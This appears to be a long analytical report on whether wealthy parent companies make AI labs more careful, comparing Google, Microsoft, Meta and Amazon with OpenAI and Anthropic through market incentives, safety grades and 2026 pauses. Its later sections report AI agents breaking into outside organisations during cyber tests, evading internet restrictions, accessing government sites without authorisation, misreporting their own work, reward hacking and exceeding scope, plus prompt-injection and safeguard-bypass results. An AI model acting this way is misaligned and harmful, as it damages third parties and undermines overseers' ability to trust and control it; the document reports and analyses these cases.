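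Google's share of American search advertising was falling before chatbots arrived. The Economist's *Is Google’s 20-year dominance of search in peril?*, written after ChatGPT's launch, cited a forecast that it would drop to 54 percent, from 67 percent in 2016. Amazon's share had risen from 3 to 23 percent over roughly the same period. The article did not consider Amazon an existential threat to Google, because people who search for products on Amazon still use Google for other questions. A chatbot could take the whole market because it can answer almost any question.

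The feared collapse hasn't happened so far. That doesn't mean Google was wrong to worry, because it responded by putting AI answers into search and building Gemini, and nobody can observe what its revenue would have been otherwise. Its managers can treat the growth as proof that hurrying worked, but a critic can just as reasonably take it as evidence that search was in less danger than managers believed and that Google could have waited longer in 2023.

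Google is also moving slowly on chatbot advertising. In January 2026 OpenAI, which was projecting a $14 billion loss for the year, announced that it would start testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States. Hassabis then told Ina Fried, in Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads*, that Google had "no plans" for advertisements in Gemini and felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions". He argued that people use an assistant because they expect it to work for them, and that nobody had fully worked out how advertising fits with that.

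Here, search profits clearly gave Google time that a standalone lab lacked. But Google used that time to delay making money from Gemini while it kept releasing new versions. An assistant without advertisements may also attract users from one that has them. A parent company's money can therefore help its AI division compete harder while easing the pressure on it to earn money.

### Hassabis on commercial pressure

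Hassabis has argued for caution for years. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he told Time in an interview published in January 2023. DeepMind was then holding back its chatbot Sparrow to add features such as citing sources. He has also said he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer. In February 2025 he told Axios that AI becomes harder to keep safe as its development becomes more of a race, and that rules would have to be international to work.

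Hassabis has also given reasons for going ahead. In 2022 DeepMind published its Chinchilla research, which showed how to train more capable models with the same computing power. Its ethics board had discussed whether publishing would help less scrupulous firms, but DeepMind went ahead partly because, as Hassabis put it, "we weren't the only people to know". This was before ChatGPT, so the argument that others would do it anyway predates Google's code red. By 2026 he was applying a similar argument to Google's core business, saying "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will."

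In January 2026 Hassabis told Albergotti that slower progress caused by shortages of memory chips "may be a good thing", because society had a lot to think through before AGI. That month he also told Fried that commercial pressures were "actually driving the right type of behavior". He meant mainly that business customers demand guarantees about safety, security and the treatment of their data. He thought this could be a "training run" for the greater risks of AI systems that act on their own.

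These statements are compatible. A bank that buys Gemini will insist that the model doesn't leak its customers' records, and Google has a commercial reason to comply. The bank has much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would affect everyone, whichever supplier it chose. Customers can also reward only the tests they know about, so it matters when safety documents are published. Commercial pressure can therefore make a product safer while also making a more dangerous one appear sooner.

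His opinions are limited evidence because of his position inside Google. He wanted more time, but he also wanted to win, and Mallaby reports the common criticism that he is "consumed with winning the race". It's unclear whether he would have moved more slowly if DeepMind had become independent, because he would then have had to raise money from investors who were watching ChatGPT too.

### What changed, if Google was rich all along?

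Google had the money to wait in both 2021 and 2023. Alphabet's revenue for 2022 was nearly $283 billion, mostly from search advertising. Yet Google sped up its reviews and accepted an imperfect launch, whereas the slack claim predicts that it would stay about as cautious as before. In terms of the earlier example, the established firm still earned its old profit, but the probability of a rival's launch had gone from low to certain, and the accident risk the firm was prepared to take had risen with it.

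Besides threatening Google's search business, ChatGPT showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would forgive its mistakes. Once people were used to a chatbot that made things up, a similar fault in Google's product would do less damage to the company's reputation. Google might therefore have released Bard even if its search profits had been safe. The technology had also improved, but that can hardly explain a change of policy within a few weeks.

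The language that Google's managers used favours the defence claim. They called a code red and spoke of the company's future, which is much stronger language than they would have needed to say that the public had become more tolerant. But their alarm doesn't show how much profit was at stake, and Google's lawyers and witnesses had reasons to describe the threat differently at different times. At the 2023 trial, less than a year after the alarm, its executives played down the importance of chatbots.

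Google's history is therefore strong evidence that search profits are not enough to keep a company cautious. It is weaker evidence that those profits caused Google to hurry, because any company with a good unreleased chatbot might have launched it in response to ChatGPT.

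## Are Microsoft, Meta and Amazon defending their core businesses too?

Google sped up its AI work when a chatbot looked able to replace search, its main product. AI can also improve a core business, for example by choosing advertisements that more people click on. It can bring in customers too, as when an AI lab rents computers from a cloud company. A cloud company may lose little by delaying its own model but a great deal if every lab slows down.

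### Microsoft attacked search and defended Office

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, which had only a few percent of the market. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the Financial Times that month that profit margins in search would fall from then on. He argued that any profit from search was extra income for Microsoft, whereas Google had to defend all of its search profit. A Microsoft finance executive told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in annual revenue.

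In search, then, Microsoft was in the position of the newcomer in Arrow's argument. It was one of the richest companies in the world, but it had almost no search profit to lose. The replacement effect depends on what a firm already earns in a particular market, not on its wealth overall.

Within days, the chatbot was producing threats and declarations of love in long conversations, as well as messages urging Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, to leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and fifty a day, explaining that very long sessions confused the model. It began to relax the limits the following week. This restraint did Microsoft little harm, and Bing had far less reputation to lose than Google's search engine did.

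Microsoft has much more at stake in office software. It charges companies for each employee who uses Microsoft 365, so an AI agent that did the work of several employees could reduce Microsoft's subscription sales. Microsoft's results for July to September 2026 eased investors' fears that AI threatens its "software empire", according to CNA, a Singaporean news outlet.

Microsoft is defending its core business by selling AI itself. It puts assistants into the software that companies already use, and its Copilot Cowork agent lets users switch between models. It has also released cheaper models for companies that find AI expensive to run. Azure's quarterly revenue grew 48 percent in a year to $33.2 billion. If a company replaces an office program with an agent that runs on Azure, Microsoft still gets paid, though perhaps less.

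Microsoft needs quick access to a good model to defend Office in this way, but it doesn't need to train the model itself. An October 2025 agreement gave it rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. A delay at Microsoft's own AI division therefore hurts Microsoft much less than a delay in adding another company's new model to its products.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might run away from it. The promise is easier to believe because Microsoft could keep it and still sell OpenAI's models. But keeping it might do little for safety, because Suleyman was talking about what Microsoft develops, and a customer who could not get a powerful Microsoft model might buy an equally powerful OpenAI model from Microsoft instead. He also did not say what test result would make Microsoft stop.

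AI is also hurting another of Microsoft's older businesses without competing with it. Revenue from Windows licences and devices fell 22 percent in a year. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room* attributes the fall to demand for AI, which has caused a shortage of memory chips and made computers more expensive. Microsoft could not have prevented this by slowing its own AI work, because other companies would have bought the chips.

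### Why is Meta afraid of being late?

AI already helps Meta earn more from advertising. Meta (2026) reported that between July and September it showed 10 percent more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 14 percent more for each one. These two increases account for nearly all of its 26 percent rise in revenue. Its executives credit AI that targets advertisements and keeps people using the apps, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Jumps 3% After-Hours After Q3 Revenue Beats Expectations*.

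But an AI system that picks advertisements is very different from a frontier model that writes software or acts on its own, and in 2025 Meta's frontier models seem to have contributed little to its advertising systems. In a September 2025 interview, recounted in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, Mark Zuckerberg told the journalist Alex Heath that an agent built on Meta's Llama 4 model had improved parts of the Facebook algorithm. He said that such changes were still "a low percentage of the overall improvements", though he expected the share to grow. At least in 2025, Meta could probably have delayed its next frontier model without losing much advertising income.

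Zuckerberg's fear of depending on other companies better explains his hurry. People reach Facebook and Instagram mostly through phones whose software Apple and Google control. In 2021 Apple began letting iPhone users stop apps from tracking them, and Meta later said this would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms* (Wallace, 2026) connects this history to Meta's AI spending and quotes a 2024 post in which Zuckerberg called being limited by Apple's rules "one of my formative experiences". It also points out that Meta caused some of the friction itself, for instance with a research app that paid teenagers for access to the data on their phones.

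Agents could put Meta in the same position again. If people ask an assistant made by Google or OpenAI to choose their shoes, that company will decide whether Meta's advertisements matter. Meta's own agent, Muse, launched in September 2026, can shop for its users, which could also damage Meta's advertising business. Muse had about 11 million downloads after 40 days, while 3.6 billion people use Meta's apps every day, so it can't have displaced much advertising yet. In October 2026, Zuckerberg played down the wish for control, saying that owning the technology is mainly about "being able to build the best things".

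Zuckerberg made his most direct argument for speed in the September 2025 interview with Heath for the podcast Access. He said it would be "very unfortunate" if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he thought the risk was "higher on the other side". He imagined a company that prepares for superintelligence in five years when it is possible in three, leaving it badly placed for what he expects to be the most important technology in history (Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*).

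Whether the argument works depends on two numbers he didn't give. Let C be the money wasted by building too early, L the loss from building too late, and p the probability that superintelligence arrives early. Building early is the better bet if

p·L > (1 − p)·C

If C is $200 billion and p is one-third, being late has to cost more than $400 billion. If p is only 10 percent, it has to cost more than $1.8 trillion, about 20 years of Meta's operating income at the latest quarterly rate, excluding its legal charge. Zuckerberg must therefore think that early superintelligence is fairly likely or that it will be worth far more than Meta's present business. In the second case, he is mainly pursuing a new prize, and a guarantee that AI would never hurt Facebook would not slow him much.

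Zuckerberg was answering a question about a financial bubble, so he compared two commercial losses and left out the chance that a rushed model does serious harm. He contrasted Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on raising more money, and acknowledged that Meta's survival doesn't depend on AI. The slack claim starts from the same premise, but Zuckerberg drew the opposite conclusion, that being able to survive a mistake was a reason to take a bigger gamble.

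Zuckerberg's account suggests that Meta's spending created its own pressure, although a firm can build data centres early and still test its models slowly. Meta released its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, on 12 October 2026. In an interview that day, he told Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, that at the end of 2025 Meta was about to "write this check" for $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the models. He asked Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, whether he was sure it would work. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, notes that the figure was off the cuff, but Meta does expect to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026.

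Wang wasn't sure, and could offer only a "vibe report" on his team's progress, according to NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work*. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, took him aside several times and told him, as he remembers it, that "this model has to work" and that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". The two men told this story on the day they announced that the gamble had paid off, so they may have exaggerated the drama. Even so, the head of an AI division who has heard this from the finance chief will find it hard to ask for six more months of testing, and Meta had already committed so much of its financial slack that it had less room for a delay.

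Zuckerberg told Heath that he set his researchers no deadlines, because they already put plenty of pressure on themselves and a deadline would lead them to settle for an easier problem. A lab short of cash could hardly give its researchers that freedom. Zuckerberg's aim was a better model, and he didn't mention safety.

Idle machines would also cost Meta more than they cost the three cloud companies, which can rent theirs out. Zuckerberg estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, plus roughly $15 billion a year to operate. Leaving one idle for three months would waste almost $4 billion in operating costs, less any savings on electricity. Meta has no cloud business yet, but Zuckerberg has confirmed plans for one, and having it would make a pause in training cheaper.

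Zuckerberg may not regard withholding a model as restraint. In September 2026 he criticised labs that train more advanced models without releasing them, calling this "quite dangerous", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He worries more about a few people controlling a very capable system than about many people having it. Many people with no financial stake in Meta share this view, but it is also convenient for the company. As Fortune (2025) recalled, he has said that Meta's business doesn't rely on selling access to AI models, so giving a model away costs Meta less than it would cost OpenAI. Meta has still delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

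### Why doesn't Amazon need the best model?

Most of Amazon's profit comes from renting out computers, and nearly everyone in the AI race rents some. AWS, its cloud business, had sales of $46 billion between July and September 2026, 39 percent more than a year before. AWS customers can also buy finished models through its Bedrock service. In its latest results, Amazon listed new models on Bedrock from OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Bedrock's traffic, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), had grown nearly seventeenfold in a year.

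Reselling a model can be very profitable for a company that didn't pay to train it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who bought Claude through one of these three companies' clouds. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Sales through the clouds came to about $7.8 billion, and Anthropic's fees to such partners rose by $2.7 billion from a very low level. This means the clouds kept as much as a third of what these customers paid. The share may be lower, because the fees also cover some other partners.

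Amazon still can't ignore the quality of the models it sells. A bank that keeps its records on AWS will probably buy its AI there too, as long as AWS offers a model good enough for the job. For years Microsoft was the only large cloud company that could sell OpenAI's main models, which gave customers a reason to leave Amazon. Amazon protects itself from this partly by training rival models, but mainly by making sure that several labs want to sell through its cloud.

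Amazon would therefore lose little if its own Nova models came out six months late, but an industry-wide slowdown could cost it much more. If a slowdown cut AWS's growth over the next year from 40 to 20 percent, annual sales would be about $37 billion lower than otherwise, and at the current profit margin operating income would be about $14 billion lower. The actual loss would be larger, since Amazon would still have to pay for many of the machines it had ordered. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, would also have to explain the shortfall to investors, whom he has told to expect growth of over 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

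Amazon's retail business is more exposed to AI than its cloud business. An agent that buys things for a customer doesn't look at the advertisements beside the search results, and it can compare prices on other sites in seconds. Amazon defended its retail business in court rather than with a faster model when it sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon's site.

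### What does part of a rival lab buy?

Google and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in OpenAI. The labs have agreed to spend much more on computing from these companies than they received from them in investment.

| Investor and lab | Stake or investment | Computing the lab has agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Google in Anthropic | 13.7%, no votes | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 |
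| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.7%, no votes | At least $110 billion through April 2036 |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, agreed in November 2025 | $44.9 billion |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025 | A further $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 |
| Amazon in OpenAI | Up to $50 billion, announced in February 2026 | $38 billion, plus $100 billion added in February 2026 |

The Anthropic stakes are those expected after the company's stock market listing, according to an amended prospectus of 17 November 2026 described in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The computing contracts come from Anthropic's October prospectus. The OpenAI rows come from the companies' own announcements. OpenAI has since raised more money, so Microsoft's share has probably shrunk.

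Reports on Amazon's stake in Anthropic give very different percentages because they count different things. In October, Bloomberg calculated about 9 percent after counting every share that could be issued. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* mentions a 12 percent cap, which must use another measure, since Amazon had refused to waive an ownership cap and still expected to own 14.7 percent. Amazon would own 23.8 percent if it exchanged all its convertible loans for shares.

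When a customer switches from Gemini to Claude, Google can recover some of the lost profit because it sells computing to Anthropic and owns part of the company. Suppose the customer had been paying Google $100, of which $40 was profit, and now pays Anthropic $100 instead. Anthropic spent about 55 percent of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. If half of that spending went to Google, and Google earned its usual cloud margin of about 36 percent, it would get back about $10. Its share of Anthropic's operating profit would add only about $1. But if the customer bought Claude through Google Cloud, Google might also keep a fee of about $33, which would cover the rest of the lost profit before the costs of selling.

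The figures for Gemini's profit and the division of Anthropic's computing are invented, but under most assumptions the sales contracts matter much more than the shares. The contracts reduce the money Google would lose by holding back a model if its customers went to Anthropic instead. Google owns no part of OpenAI and doesn't resell OpenAI's main models in the same way, so it would recover much less from customers who switched to OpenAI.

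Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop explained in 2000 that a firm owning part of a competitor without controlling it has less reason to compete hard, because it shares in the competitor's gains. The competitor has no such reason to hold back. Anthropic earns nothing when somebody buys Gemini, and its founders control the votes, so these stakes may make Google compete less hard without having the same effect on Anthropic.

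Microsoft's main financial tie to OpenAI is a share of its revenue, which gives Microsoft a reason to favor early sales. The Daily Upside reports that Microsoft is entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, under a deal the two companies amended in April 2026. Microsoft receives its share even if OpenAI sells its products at a loss, whereas a shareholder would lose money. Unless the agreement caps the total, Microsoft would also prefer OpenAI to sell a product in 2030 rather than in 2031, after the entitlement ends.

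The same article puts Microsoft's income from this agreement at $10 billion in a single quarter, which is hard to believe. At a 20 percent share, OpenAI would have needed $50 billion in revenue in three months, more than four times what Anthropic earned between April and June. The $10 billion probably includes other payments, or income Microsoft recorded in advance.

The cloud companies' stakes in AI developers also fund more competitors in the AI race. Amazon has invested $13 billion or $18 billion in Anthropic, depending on the report, and has promised up to $15 billion more. Without such money, Anthropic might have had to stay smaller or sell itself. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the same resources among more firms makes the race more dangerous. But the cloud companies may have also increased the total resources, in which case the effect depends on how many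 firms are racing.

The conditions on the money are more clearly a problem for restraint. Amazon releases its $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A lab that delayed a release for safety might miss a target and lose funding it needed to get through the delay.

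Anthropic must also pay for a minimum amount of computing whether or not it uses it. The Google and Amazon contracts alone average about $27 billion a year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic's revenue from April to June was $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion at an annual rate. Like Alphabet's own commitments, the contracts leave room for a pause in training but make it much harder to give up a popular product. Google and Amazon collect steady income from a lab that has taken on the fixed costs, so some of the industry's financial slack has moved from the standalone labs to their suppliers.

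An investor doesn't always protect the lab it has invested in. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic switched them off for everybody. *Anthropic pulls Fable and Mythos access worldwide* (Keegan, 2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that talks between Jassy and officials had prompted the order. Amazon's researchers said they had bypassed some of Fable 5's security restrictions. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other companies' models might have it too.

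If the report is right, Amazon helped to stop the sale of a product that would have earned it money as a shareholder, cloud provider and reseller. It may have acted out of concern for security, which would be real restraint, although Anthropic bore most of the cost. Amazon also sells competing models, so it still had something to offer customers after the order. The report doesn't establish Amazon's motive.

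Cloud companies might be useful to an agreement on pacing because they know how much computing their customers book. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint becomes harder when firms can't see whether a rival has stopped. Google or Amazon could probably notice if Anthropic ended a very large training run on their machines. But they also compete with Anthropic, which already warns in its prospectus that they can see its prices and commercial terms. Anthropic would therefore have good reason to prefer an independent inspector.

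The table sets out how AI affects each firm's core business, and which kind of slowdown the firm has most reason to avoid.

| Firm | Core business | Effect of AI on it | Direction of the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Search advertising | Could replace it, though search revenue is still growing | Hurry with its own models; its cloud and its stake in Anthropic recover part of the cost of a delay |
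| Microsoft | Office software and cloud | Could replace some software; increases demand for Azure | Can wait with its own models while it has OpenAI's; loses from a slowdown at OpenAI or across the industry |
| Meta | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram | Improves targeting; other firms' agents could come between Meta and its users | Hurry with its own models; has no cloud business yet to use idle machines |
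| Amazon | Cloud computing | Increases demand from nearly every lab and its customers | Little need to hurry with its own models; strong reason to avoid an industry-wide slowdown |

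## Are labs with rich parent companies more careful?

If large core profits made companies careful, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs should test their models more thoroughly than OpenAI and Anthropic do, or delay them more often. In 2026 the two standalone labs got better safety grades and announced the most pauses. But some of those pauses followed accidents the labs caused themselves, and the standalone labs differ from the AI divisions in other ways besides having no parent company.

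### Who grades the companies?

The most detailed public comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to reduce large-scale risks, especially those from AI. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts gave the grades, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK AI Security Institute.

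The Institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from technical reports, company policies, benchmark results and news coverage. They also sent every company a questionnaire, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered. Each expert graded the domains in their field and decided how much each indicator should count. The Institute averaged these grades for each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

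| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |

Grades run from 0 points for an F to 4 for an A. The index leaves out Microsoft and Amazon because the Institute chose companies mainly by how well their models rank and whether they keep investing in new ones.

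Both standalone labs score higher than both AI divisions, the opposite of what the slack claim predicts. This isn't very surprising with only four companies, because the standalone labs would take the top two places one time in six even if ownership had nothing to do with the scores. OpenAI's lead over Google is also small, at 0.27 points, less than one step on the grading scale. Google leads Meta by 0.69 points, although both are very rich and make most of their money from advertising.

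The other five companies make a pattern even harder to see. Alibaba Cloud, which belongs to the Chinese retail giant Alibaba, scored 0.87, while Z.ai, a Chinese developer with no parent company, scored 0.88 under the same national rules. Mistral, a standalone French lab, came last with 0.33, so independence alone evidently doesn't make a lab careful.

The grades also measure restraint rather indirectly, because a company can earn some of these points with little effort, for instance by publishing its chatbot's instructions or its whistleblowing policy. One indicator is whether the company supports a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether it answered the Institute's questionnaire. Converting the letter grades back into points and leaving out the domains for governance and information sharing shrinks Anthropic's lead over Google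 from 0.6 to about 0.4, while OpenAI's lead stays at about 0.15.

Google got the same C+ for risk assessment as the two standalone labs, and Meta did worse. Money should help most in this area, since a company can buy computing time for tests and pay outsiders to run them. A human uplift trial is a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people to cause harm, and none of the nine companies had run one on its flagship model. Reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had no formal audit of its safety tests, though Alphabet could easily pay for both an audit and an uplift trial.

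The changes since the previous edition, in winter 2025, don't suggest that grades rise and fall with cash either. Alphabet's free cash flow was falling fast, but Google DeepMind kept its C. Meta rose from D to D+, and OpenAI fell from C+ to C. This is only weak evidence, because a shortage of cash might take longer than half a year to affect safety work.

### Testing the models instead of the companies

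SaferAI, a nonprofit research group, also ranks companies' safety frameworks. But the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so agreement between the two would mean little. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, from the AI safety startup Gray Swan, tests how models behave and is a better check.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes results on reward hacking, which is when a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 percent of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. The figure for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8 percent. Flash is one of Google's cheaper models, so setting it beside OpenAI's flagship is a little unfair. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, which means that no Google model of any size came higher than eighth.

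Google's models were the best at resisting prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers took over Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 percent. Anthropic's models did almost as well. Google has a commercial reason to be good at this, since it wants its agents to read people's email and browse the web for them.

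Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The results also concern finished models, and a company can build a well-behaved model without ever delaying one.

### What happened to the promises to pause?

In a safety framework, a company sets out which AI capabilities it would consider dangerous and what it would do if a model reached them. Some early frameworks included a promise to stop. By the summer of 2026, the index's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned that promise.

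Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism because its promise had been the firmest. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this with a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. This is almost exactly what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model predicts, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. One of the index's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

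The table gives the versions that the reviewers read and their main findings on stopping.

| Company | Framework | What it promises about stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 | To consider a pause, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | To halt development at the "Critical" level until it has safeguards; may adjust its requirements because of competitors |
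| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Reviewers found the earlier pause commitments effectively void |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Reviewers found that it had retreated from its earlier pause commitments |

The reviewers also asked who could enforce a halt. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear whether any internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases. A rich parent company could create a body with the power to stop releases at very little cost, so a shortage of money can't explain the lack of one.

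The escape clauses about competitors fit poorly with the claim that a rich parent gives a lab slack to be careful. A standalone lab might need such a clause because a long pause could drive away its investors. Google and Meta don't have that worry, yet they also retreated from their promises. They seem to be protecting their market position rather than their solvency, and search profits protect market position less well.

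Weaker wording in companies' published frameworks may instead reflect legal caution. The European Union and several American states have begun to regulate frontier models, and companies comply partly by publishing these frameworks. Lawyers tend to advise against firm promises in a document that a regulator will read. This would affect rich and poor companies alike, and it would mean that weaker wording doesn't always show that a company intends to be less careful.

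OpenAI's framework is the one that visibly changed a company's plans in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI slowed development of its next model, Astra, in August because the framework required it. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework less than two weeks later.

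### Who held something back in 2026?

After an accident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It says in *Path to Astra* that it needed the time to strengthen its network isolation, monitoring and alignment training. *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

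OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also gives a reason for slowing down besides the accident: early evidence that Astra might reach the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. Astra had played no part in the break-in. According to Axios, this could be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

OpenAI also accepted an overhead of about 20 percent in computing power from its new monitoring, Constantin reported. If a job that used 100 chips now needs 120, the same machines do about a sixth less work. That is a real sacrifice for a company as short of chips as OpenAI, and a rich parent could more easily pay for the extra computing power.

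In September an OpenAI agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to question a public chatbot. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. The company paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

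Days later OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from those whose training it had paused. This decision followed internal tests, not an accident. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the AI commentator Zvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the results. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking users for permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

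It's hard to say how much of this was restraint. Deception and unauthorised action are central safety concerns, but customers also dislike an agent that lies about its work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month before, so its customers already had a very capable model. Zvi's *AI #195* notes that OpenAI had brought out GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, a matter of weeks later. The new model had the lowest rate of reward hacking in Gray Swan's tests.

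Anthropic's first pause of the year also came after an accident. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Anthropic's second pause is the better evidence of restraint. The company postponed the start of pretraining for its next leading model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Anthropic wanted to protect the new model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. Dario Amodei,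 Anthropic's chief executive, said that no security incident had caused the delay. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost with a hostile tone, says that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. It also quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", since leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

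Amodei announced the delay at a comfortable moment for Anthropic. The company had just released Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest model for difficult work, and its shares had gone on sale to the public eleven days earlier, on 19 November. Zvi had argued in September that Anthropic could hold some models back because of its lead. Anthropic therefore had slack, as labs with rich parent companies do, but it came from a technical lead and from investors instead of an older business. Its delay doesn't show that a lab without slack will wait.

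Meta delayed a Muse model. In September, Mark Zuckerberg attributed the delay to safety and security concerns while arguing that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so he had a motive to present Meta as already careful enough. By 12 October, the company had released Muse Wonder.

Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, but this counts as restraint only if safety was the reason. A company may also drop a model because it performs poorly or its successor is nearly ready. Google's restricted first release of Gemini 4 Argon is a more plausible example, but it didn't mean Google had slowed down. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and other sources support this count by naming Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. During those weeks, OpenAI was still explaining in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) why new requirements were slowing its releases.

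Google's agents sometimes went beyond their intended scope in testing. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after a similar discovery, but Google, the richer company, appears to have kept to its schedule. The two cases may differ greatly in seriousness, and Google may have fixed the fault before release.

### Should a pause after an accident count?

A lab that has broken into another company's systems has strong reasons to pause even if it cares only about itself. It needs to find the fault before it causes another break-in, and to reassure customers and officials. If Google had better controls in July, it would have had no such accident and no need to pause for that reason. Counting pauses would then make OpenAI look more careful than Google when it had been less careful.

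Another problem is that outsiders can count only the accidents and pauses that companies disclose. OpenAI couldn't have hidden the July break-in for long, because Hugging Face was the victim. But a large company that stopped a training run after a worrying test might never mention it, and the pause wouldn't show up in its accounts.

Excluding acts that followed an accident, the standalone labs have three examples of restraint: OpenAI's slowdown of Astra over cyber risk, its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic's delay in pretraining. The labs with rich parent companies have two, Meta's delay and Google's limited release of Argon. The standalone labs seem to have given up more, mainly because Anthropic's delay affects a whole generation of models, but the difference is much smaller than it appears from the list of announcements.

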